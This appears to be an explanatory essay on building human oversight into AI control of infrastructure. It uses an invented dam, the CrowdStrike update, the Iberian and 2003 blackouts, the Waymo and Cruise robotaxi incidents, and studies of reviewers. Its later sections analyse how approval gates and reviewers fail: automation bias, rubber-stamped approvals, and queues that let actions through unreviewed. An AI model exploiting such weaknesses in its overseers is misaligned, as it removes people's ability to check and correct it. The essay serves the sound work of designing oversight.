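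A small step can also look safe when there is a threshold ahead. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's limit was 420. ENTSO-E found that the Spanish limit was too close to the level at which generators disconnect. If an AI had raised the voltage one kilovolt at a time, each step would have looked harmless until the first generators disconnected, which would have pushed the voltage up further and disconnected others. In the real blackout, three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds, so there would have been no time to go back a step. Engineers have to find such thresholds by other means, such as checking protection system settings, before they rely on small steps.

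### Safe places to stop

After a blackout, operators rebuild the grid in pieces because the whole system is too large to restart at once. They begin with black-start power stations, which can start without electricity from the grid. Each one supplies a small area, called an island. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because a block too large for the island's generators would drag down the frequency and black out the island again. Before joining two islands, operators match the islands' frequency and voltage and bring their alternating currents into step.

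Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30 on the day of the blackout, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first black-start attempts failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly, but operators restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00. A failure in a separate island cannot spread to the others, so operators can retry without losing everything they have rebuilt. This protection weakens as they join the islands.

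An island that supplies its own customers is a reasonable place to stop. Many switching sequences, like the one described earlier, have no such stopping point. For example, if the equipment requires an AI to disconnect a district's old line before connecting a new one, pausing for a check between the two steps would turn a two-second interruption into a half-hour blackout.

### Opening the dam's gate in three steps

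The gate at the invented dam meets all three conditions reasonably well. At two in the morning, 700 cubic metres of water a second are flowing in and 500 are flowing out. The AI proposes opening the gate from 50 to 70 per cent. It could make 10 per cent of that increase first, then 30 per cent, then all of it.

Suppose the nearest river gauge is 20 minutes downstream, and a simulator predicts that the river there will rise 2 centimetres for every extra 10 cubic metres a second of flow. Before the first step, the control system sounds a siren and confirms that no crew has signed in to work in the riverbed.

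| Start | Gate | Outflow (m³ per second) | Check | Abort rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 52% | 520 | By 2:30, the river has risen 3 to 5 cm and cameras show nobody near the water | If not, return to 50% |
| 2:30 | 56% | 560 | By 3:00, the river has risen 10 to 14 cm in total and the riverside path is dry | If not, return to 52% |
| 3:00 | 70% | 700 | The total rise stays below 45 cm (the simulator predicts 40) | If not, return to 56% and call the engineer |

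The first step has to be large enough to have a measurable effect. An opening of 50.2 per cent would raise the river by less than half a centimetre, a change that waves would hide. A missing gauge reading should count as a failed check, so the dam needs a second gauge in case the storm washes the first one away.

Each abort rule returns the gate to its starting position or to one that has already passed its check. The reservoir keeps rising after an abort, so the rule has to leave time for another plan. If the second check fails and the gate returns to 52 per cent, operators have until about 4:45 to start a full opening. If both early checks pass but nobody is available to approve the last step, the gate can stay at 56 per cent until about 5:20. The original deadline was about 4:20, so the two small steps give operators another hour.

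The weak point of this plan is the jump from 56 to 70 per cent. If the river overflows a levee once it has risen 30 centimetres, the first two checks will pass and the last step will flood the land behind it. A survey of the levee would reveal this beforehand. An extra half-hour stop at 63 per cent, where the predicted rise is 26 centimetres, would let operators see how close the water was to overflowing. The reservoir would rise only about 5 centimetres more during the added delay.

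### Staging compared with waiting

Unlike a plain waiting period, staged commitment lets the AI start releasing water from the dam immediately and gather evidence from the river. The drawbacks of each plan are easy to compare.

| Plan | Rise in the reservoir before the gate reaches 70% |
|---|---|
| Open fully at once | 4.5 cm |
| Wait 30 minutes, then open fully | 22.5 cm |
| Open in three steps, the last starting after an hour | 31 cm |
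| Wait an hour, then open fully | 40.5 cm |

Staging uses up more of the margin than a half-hour wait, though less than a wait of the same length. In return, it limits the damage if the simulator is wrong. Water takes 20 minutes to reach the gauge, and in that time a full opening could release up to 240,000 cubic metres of extra water into the river, compared with 24,000 for the first small step. An engineer who needs 20 minutes to log in would also arrive in time to see the first real reading.

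Waiting is better when even the first step could do serious harm and someone can check for the danger without acting. If a person may be standing in the riverbed, an operator should look at the camera before the gate moves at all. The check might take two minutes, and the AI could then start moving the gate in steps. Some actions, such as closing a breaker, cannot be divided into steps, so operators can only review them first or approve them in advance.

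### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Staging can also mean sending a change to a few machines before the rest. CrowdStrike, a security company, released new versions of its main software this way, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It did not stage the small files that tell the software which new kinds of attack to look for, because those had to go out quickly.

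At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed computers running Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the company's software examine a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but it had already reached machines that were online and running a recent version of the software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

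The effects on transport lasted much longer than 78 minutes. Five US airlines grounded flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Travel Disruptions and DOT Aviation Consumer Protection Rules* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while United cancelled nearly 1,500. Withdrawing the file was a fast abort step, but it did not revive computers that had already crashed. United's staff had to repair more than 26,000 computers and other devices one at a time at 365 airports, according to the Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage*.

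CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of earlier files among the reasons for trusting the file that caused the failure. Four files of the same type had worked since March. But all four accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never tried to read that field. The earlier files had therefore not tested the part that failed. The same was true of the early phases of the Rogers upgrade, which had lowered that project's risk rating.

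CrowdStrike could have tested the new file by sending it to a few machines first. If the company had started with 1 in 1,000 of the machines that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, probably within minutes, and it could have stopped there.

CrowdStrike now releases these files to successively larger groups of machines, called rings. It waits after each ring to collect data, and withdraws the file if problems appear. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can schedule updates later for critical machines than for test machines, or stay on a chosen version. The software can also detect repeated crashes and put the machine into a safe mode by itself. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates in rings and monitor the results.

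Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap more than a year later. It staged its software releases, but changes to settings spread worldwide within seconds. InfoQ (2026) links this to widespread failures, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the system the company built to release settings gradually and reverse them automatically. The new safeguards also brought risks, as an outage on 20 February 2026 began with a change that Cloudflare (2026) had made under the same programme to automate a manual task.

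Both companies staged the changes they considered software but not those they considered data. A utility could make the same mistake by testing each new AI model for weeks while letting staff change its instructions or operating limits at every site in an afternoon. Staging across sites is also less informative for a utility than for CrowdStrike. Millions of Windows computers are similar enough that a few thousand can reveal a fault in the rest, but a gate opening that works at one dam may flood a town below another.

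## What delay has cost in real emergencies

Taking small steps, finding a second person and waiting for a scheduled window all postpone the full response to a problem. The delay rarely matters on an ordinary day, but in an emergency it can do more harm than the mistake it guards against. Two blackouts and two incidents with driverless cars show how. An AI was waiting for a person's permission in only one of the four. In the blackouts, the delays came from slow manual work and from operators who did not know they had to act. In the other driverless car incident, the car moved when it should have waited.

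### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can also absorb it and adjust automatically as the voltage changes. But most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.

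The times below come from ENTSO-E, from the same expert panel's earlier slides, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ENTSO-E, 2025), and from the Spanish grid operator's account, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The voltage starts to swing noticeably |
| 12:03 | An oscillation makes the voltage swing by up to 30 kilovolts for nearly five minutes. Operators connect more lines, cut exports to France and disconnect reactors, because the voltage is low |
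| 12:16 | The oscillation returns, and operators disconnect more reactors |
| 12:19 | A slower oscillation begins, and operators cut exports to France and Portugal |
| 12:22 | The voltage starts to rise across the country, and operators begin reconnecting reactors |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
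| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Disconnecting the reactors made sense while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. But the extra lines and lower exports left each line carrying less current, which raised the voltage once the oscillations had died away. Operators then needed the reactors they had just disconnected. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand.

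Automatic switching would have been faster. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US research institute for the electricity industry, reports that France's grid operator has automated about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession in response to a seven-second fault, helping to prevent a collapse. Similar equipment in Spain would probably have connected more reactors in the ten minutes after the voltage began to rise.

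It is uncertain whether that would have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that reactors cannot make up for power stations that fail to adjust as the voltage changes, and ENTSO-E's panel found several interacting causes. Both sides also have an interest in the dispute. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, while Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on power stations that absorbed less reactive power than it says the rules required.

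Once the Granada transformer had disconnected, nobody had time to review anything. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect. The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first major disconnection.

Operators had far more time earlier in the day. The voltage had been swinging for two hours, which was long enough for slow decisions such as starting another power station. After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica chose a gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage and scheduled it for 14:00. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, so operators would have had to order it by about 11:00 to have it running by 12:32.

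They may not have had enough evidence by then. Red Eléctrica maintains that even at noon no one could have predicted what followed. EPRI is more critical, pointing out that high voltage had already disconnected some large customers at around 10:30 and that operators did not respond by running the grid more cautiously. In control-room recordings that Endesa supplied and EPRI reviewed, operators said they were short of plants that could control voltage in the south, and that the market's price order was an obstacle to getting more.

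Red Eléctrica had hours to make an even earlier decision. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable for the next day. According to ENTSO-E, another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. A second engineer could have checked that decision without delaying anything urgent. Red Eléctrica therefore had time for a half-hour deliberation delay at 10:30, but not at 12:22, when the collapse was eleven minutes away.

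Acting too quickly also caused harm. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of a direct-current link. Control rooms typically have software that checks whether the grid could survive another failure, but it may run only every five to fifteen minutes. EPRI warns that operators who switch equipment faster than the software runs may put the grid in a high-risk state without knowing it.

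Some plants also disconnected too soon. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was about 418 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. Spanish rules required plants on the 400-kilovolt network to withstand 440 kilovolts for at least an hour. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, and some plants disconnected the instant they measured a high voltage. A short built-in delay might have kept some of them running. Engineers would set that delay in advance, just long enough to ignore a disturbance the plant can withstand.

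The grid's last automatic defence, load shedding, made the high voltage worse. As plants disconnected and the frequency fell, automatic equipment cut off some customers. It worked as designed, but cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. Engineers had approved the response in advance for a shortage of power, and it was triggered in the same way whether the shortage was ordinary or caused by high voltage.

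### The North American blackout of August 2003

Load shedding could have helped greatly in Ohio on 14 August 2003, but operators did not use it in time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) records that the blackout that followed began just after 4 pm and affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

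The failure began around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy controlled the grid. During the afternoon, loaded transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected one after another, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. When the last important lines into the area disconnected, the failure spread far beyond Ohio within minutes.

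Before then, operators could have cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, which would have reduced the current on the surviving lines and might have kept the failure local. That would have been an unpleasant decision, because it meant blacking out part of a city to prevent something that might never have happened.

A rough calculation suggests that the operators should have been willing to cut off some demand on quite weak evidence. Suppose they could cut 1,000 megawatts to reduce the risk of losing all 61,800. If both outages lasted equally long and did the same harm per megawatt, the cut would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of the larger blackout by more than about 1.6 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because a regional blackout takes longer to repair and people have no neighbouring district with power to go to.

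Most of the delay in Ohio came from failing to notice the problem. If an AI had spotted the overloads and recommended load shedding early in the afternoon, there would have been plenty of time for a five-minute review. By late afternoon, there might not have been.

An approval gate might also have failed because the operators would have had to approve cutting off thousands of customers while their own system showed no alarms, and they could reasonably have refused. A reviewer needs measurements that still work when the main control system fails. Otherwise, the reviewer may reject a correct warning because the faulty system shows nothing wrong.

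Utilities can approve load shedding in advance by choosing which customers to cut off and under what conditions. In Ohio, heavily loaded lines were pulling the voltage down, so load shedding would have relieved the lines and raised the voltage. In Spain, the voltage was already too high, so load shedding could have made the problem worse. A trigger based only on frequency or only on line loading can therefore help in one blackout and do harm in another.

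### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. This is an approval gate, and the car's holding state is to stand at the junction until the worker answers.

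Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable problems with dark traffic signals in the first hours of the power outage. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending remote workers far more requests for confirmation than usual. The workers took longer to answer, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up parking the cars or recalling them to their depots.

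Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. The SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

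The best-documented harm was to emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm and came across a stalled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

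At 5:32 pm, the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of total call time on hold. The same surge delayed answers to both the cars and the people trying to move them. A city needs a way to move a stalled car without relying on the staff whose delay left it there.

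The city traced 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cannot say how much of the day's disruption the cars caused, because the power cut had also jammed the streets and emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average. The backlog of requests does not explain every stalled car. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move one out of their way at about 2:20 pm, well before requests surged.

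To act faster, the cars would have had to cross without asking remote workers for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* states that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Remote workers had confirmed some of those crossings, which weakens the evidence that the cars could usually manage alone. Even if all 7,000 had been unassisted and crash-free, the true crash risk could still have been as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That would be far too high for a fleet that might cross thousands of dark signals in an evening.

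About 70 remote assistants support Waymo's cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and their backlog grew when confirmation requests arrived faster than they could answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. By then each crossing was familiar and the requests were much the same, but hundreds of cars had never sent them at once. A test that checked one car's action at a time would have found nothing unprecedented.

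Waymo's remedy lets it tell its whole fleet that a region has lost power, so cars no longer need to contact a remote worker at dark signals there (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In effect, Waymo now authorises the crossing in advance for a stated condition. It also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond before the queue gets long.

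Other remedies would change what a car does while it waits. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car awaiting help should keep moving safely or stop somewhere safe, and that pausing in a live traffic lane does neither. For example, a car could ask for help a block before the junction, or pull over to the kerb before asking. Smith also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers may need to free the blocking cars first instead of answering requests in the order they arrive. If the power cut had also brought down the mobile network, no answers would have reached the cars.

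The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the period after 5 pm, because the cars were doing what their designers had intended. They had chosen a cautious rule for a single car and had not prepared for a whole fleet following it. The streets took time to clear even after the service stopped, and the city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 pm.

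### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Two years earlier, another driverless car in San Francisco had caused serious injuries by moving when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived.

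The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. But it then classified its own collision with her as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position.

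Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the company's description of the defect: after some collisions, a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The consequences for Cruise were severe. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Koopman (2024) records that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

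Pulling over would have cleared a traffic lane, but the car didn't need to do so within seconds. In the earlier cost model, the loss from acting late was close to zero and the harm from a wrong action was enormous, so almost any delay would have been worthwhile.

A delay that applied only to unprecedented actions might not have stopped the car, though. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over was a standard response to that. A novelty detector that relied on the same classification would have found nothing unusual. A simple list of situations that require a delay would have worked better. For example, after any collision with a person, or with anything the car cannot identify, the car could be required to stay still until someone confirms that it is safe to move.

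Collisions are rare, so this rule would cause few holds. The person confirming would need a good view. Someone at the scene would be a better judge than a remote worker, who might not see a person under the car through its cameras. The rule would also need an exception for places where staying still is dangerous, such as a level crossing with a train approaching.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Time budget | What waiting did, or would have done | Could someone have approved the right response in advance? |
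|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, 2025 | Two hours at 10:30, eleven minutes at 12:22, seconds after 12:32:57 | The voltage kept rising | Yes, by setting reactors to switch automatically at chosen voltages |
| North America, 2003 | Part of an afternoon | Lines kept overloading and disconnecting | Yes, by choosing which customers to cut off and when |
| Waymo, 2025 | Probably a minute or two at a busy junction | Cars blocked traffic and emergency crews | Yes, and Waymo has since done so |
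| Cruise, 2023 | No real deadline | The car would have blocked a lane | Yes for staying still, but moving off needed a check first |

The table makes delay look worse than it usually is, because investigators write about disasters, and a wait that prevents one usually leaves nothing to investigate. If a robotaxi had stayed still after a similar collision, the only record might have been a complaint about a blocked lane. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of how often delay does more harm than good, but they can help identify when it does.

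The holding state was almost the same in the two San Francisco cases, a car standing in the road, but it was the wrong choice in front of an ambulance and the right one with a person under the wheels. Stopping when unsure is therefore not always a safe default, even for one kind of vehicle. The designer has to consider what is around the car, who needs to get past and how many other cars will stop for the same reason.

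In the blackouts, operators had less time to act as the evidence got stronger. At 10:30 in Spain, they had two hours but little reason to expect a collapse. By 12:33, the danger was obvious, but nobody could act fast enough. Early precautions should therefore require less evidence if operators can easily reverse them. Starting a gas-fired plant unnecessarily wastes fuel and money, but operators can shut it down again. If an AI had recommended starting one at 10:45, it should have got an answer within minutes, because after a half-hour review the plant could not have been running until 12:45, twelve minutes after the collapse.

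An exemption that lifts the delay in an emergency also depends on how quickly someone or something recognises the emergency. According to an extract from ENTSO-E's final report, reposted on a blog as *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds before it collapsed. Europe's incident classification scale counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage did not qualify, although it helped to black out two countries. The threshold does no harm in that scale, which is used for reporting afterwards, but an exemption with the same threshold would have kept the delay in force until the grid had collapsed.

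Approving a response in advance would have helped in all four cases, but it is not always safe. Engineers had chosen load shedding in Spain and the Cruise car's move to the side of the road beforehand, and both made matters worse. Load shedding started because the frequency was low, but the underlying problem was high voltage. The car pulled over because it had wrongly detected a side impact. The conditions for a pre-authorised action should therefore include signs that would rule the action out, and separate instruments should confirm the most important conditions.

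The pre-approved gate opening at the dam, described earlier, has the same weakness. Its conditions could all hold when another tributary has already filled the river below the dam to the top of its levees. Opening the gate would then flood the town, even though the AI had followed its instructions exactly. Operators should also require the downstream gauge to read below a set level, and if the gauge has failed, the AI should ask an operator while there is still time to answer.

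## What reviewers can do with the time

When an AI chooses an action nobody approved in advance, a delay helps only if people judge the choice better with more time. In experiments, extra time alone has done little, and what people do during the wait has mattered more. Most participants were members of the public doing short tasks on a screen, so the results are only a rough guide to control rooms.

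### Whether slower advice improves judgement

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) gave people an algorithm's advice on simple visual recognition tasks, either quickly or slowly. When the advice was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Interviews suggested that they often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Supporters of a deliberation delay would hope for this result.

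Other studies found that waiting changes how much people trust advice, whether or not the advice is good. In seven studies with 1,928 people, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans found that people thought slow algorithms were less accurate and relied on them less, but thought slow predictions from other people were more accurate (*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, 2020).

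More recent chatbots, like people, may benefit from a delay. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful, although the delay was artificial. Participants often took a long wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay did not change their behaviour, such as how often they sent a new prompt.

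A reviewer could wrongly assume that an AI has spent a thirty-minute hold checking its plan. The reviewer's screen should show when the AI chose the action and whether anything has checked it since.

The delay should also apply only to the action, so that reviewers can still get information quickly. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. Slower answers were no more likely to win visitors' votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. A reviewer who has to wait a minute for each answer about a dam may also stop asking questions.

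### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people, who had to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

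Some participants saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately. The rest had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the answer, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

| | AI's answer shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
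| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people using it still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the plain 30-second wait may have worked as well as the others, but that wait came before people saw the AI's answer. A deliberation delay starts after the AI has chosen, so a reviewer who sees the choice at the start has no chance to think independently first.

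Forcing did not improve results overall, probably because people also rejected some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of questions, so the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time without forcing and 67 per cent with it. Forcing therefore raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. In the earlier cost model, a harmful action does five times as much harm as a good one prevents, which lowers the threshold to 5 per cent. These are rough figures from a task about food, but they show why a utility should measure how many good actions its reviewers block as well as how many bad ones they catch.

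A pause after the advice can also help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer science questions, see an AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. After each question, participants rated their trust in the AI out of 10. When trust was above 8, making people wait 10 seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. When trust was below 5, showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice did not make people better at judging when to rely on it. The first pause addressed too much trust and the second too little, so the experiment doesn't show that a pause always works better after the advice than before. Each condition had only 30 participants.

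Longer tasks give a better idea of what people do with half an hour. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. They had access to an AI throughout, only in the first third, only in the last third, or not at all. People who had the AI from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes they tended to do worse than people who had started alone. In *presenting at CHI*, Fu reports that people who had the AI from the start added very few arguments of their own with the extra time, while those who started alone added many.

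The method suggested earlier for a second checker, choosing a gate opening before seeing the AI's choice, therefore suits a reviewer who has half an hour. A reviewer with only two minutes may do better to see the AI's choice immediately.

Asking reviewers to answer questions about the AI's plan has had less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group identified the plan's hidden assumptions, another predicted what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who predicted the effects of a change, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants also rated the less effective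 questions as more helpful, so a utility shouldn't choose its review form based on which one operators like.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. In a control room, operators may carry out a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Experts do this too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their results on average, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI.

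The experts also judged half the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increases reliance on automation and others found that it reduces it, so the effect probably depends on the task.

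Trust makes the bias worse. In a second experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. An AI that has run a dam well for two years will have earned a lot of trust by the time it first makes a dangerous choice.

Higher stakes may not make people more sceptical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong advice. The increase in deference was only a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that reviewers will judge better because a town is at risk.

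Reviewers also need to know how to run the plant themselves, and they lose that skill if they rarely use it. The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

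An operator who hasn't set a gate by hand for a year will find it hard to say what is wrong with an AI's plan to open one to 70 per cent. Utilities could run regular shifts with the AI switched off or in advisory mode, and measure how long staff take to stabilise the plant by themselves. If that takes an hour, a reviewer who rejects the AI's plan with thirty minutes left has no good alternative.

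### What an approval rate shows

Large numbers of people at software companies already review AI agents' actions. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The company was concerned that people stop paying close attention after approving so many, so it had a classifier, a separate AI check, decide many of the requests.

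A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 5 per cent of an AI's requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest approves about 95 per cent of all requests. A careless reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of requests at random also approves 95 per cent, but catches only 5 per cent of the harmful ones.

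To distinguish the two, a utility could mix in test requests that are known to be bad and that software blocks from reaching the equipment. With about 90 of these, it could estimate the share that reviewers catch to within roughly 10 percentage points. The tests would also give reviewers bad requests to find. When nearly every hold is a false alarm, as with the novelty detector described earlier, a reviewer might otherwise go months without seeing one.

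### How many requests one person can handle

Industrial plants have long had to limit how often their equipment interrupts people. The US standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, suggests that about six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, in which operators start to miss alarms.

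The limit for review requests should be lower than the limit for alarms, because alarms usually have prepared responses, unlike unprecedented actions. Twelve reviews an hour at six minutes each would take 72 minutes.

Even a workload that looks manageable can cause long delays. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 requests an hour. The next table uses the same simple queue as the earlier example of review times. It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that the reviewer takes requests in order without taking breaks or dropping any.

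| Requests per hour | Average wait and review | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 78% |
| 10 or more | No steady state | Grows towards 100% |

With *μ* reviews an hour and *λ* requests an hour, the average time is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours, so it rises steeply as *λ* approaches *μ*. "No steady state" means the queue tends to keep growing as long as requests arrive at that rate.

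The last column matters most for a deliberation delay. At 8 requests an hour, a thirty-minute veto window would let 37 per cent of actions go ahead before the reviewer had finished reviewing them. An approval gate that rejected unanswered requests after thirty minutes would block the same 37 per cent, good and bad alike. In both cases, the log would record a full half-hour wait for every action, including those the reviewer had not finished reviewing.

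Adding a second reviewer halves each reviewer's workload but cuts the delay by much more than half. If two people share the queue at 9.5 requests an hour, the average time falls from 2 hours to about 8 minutes.

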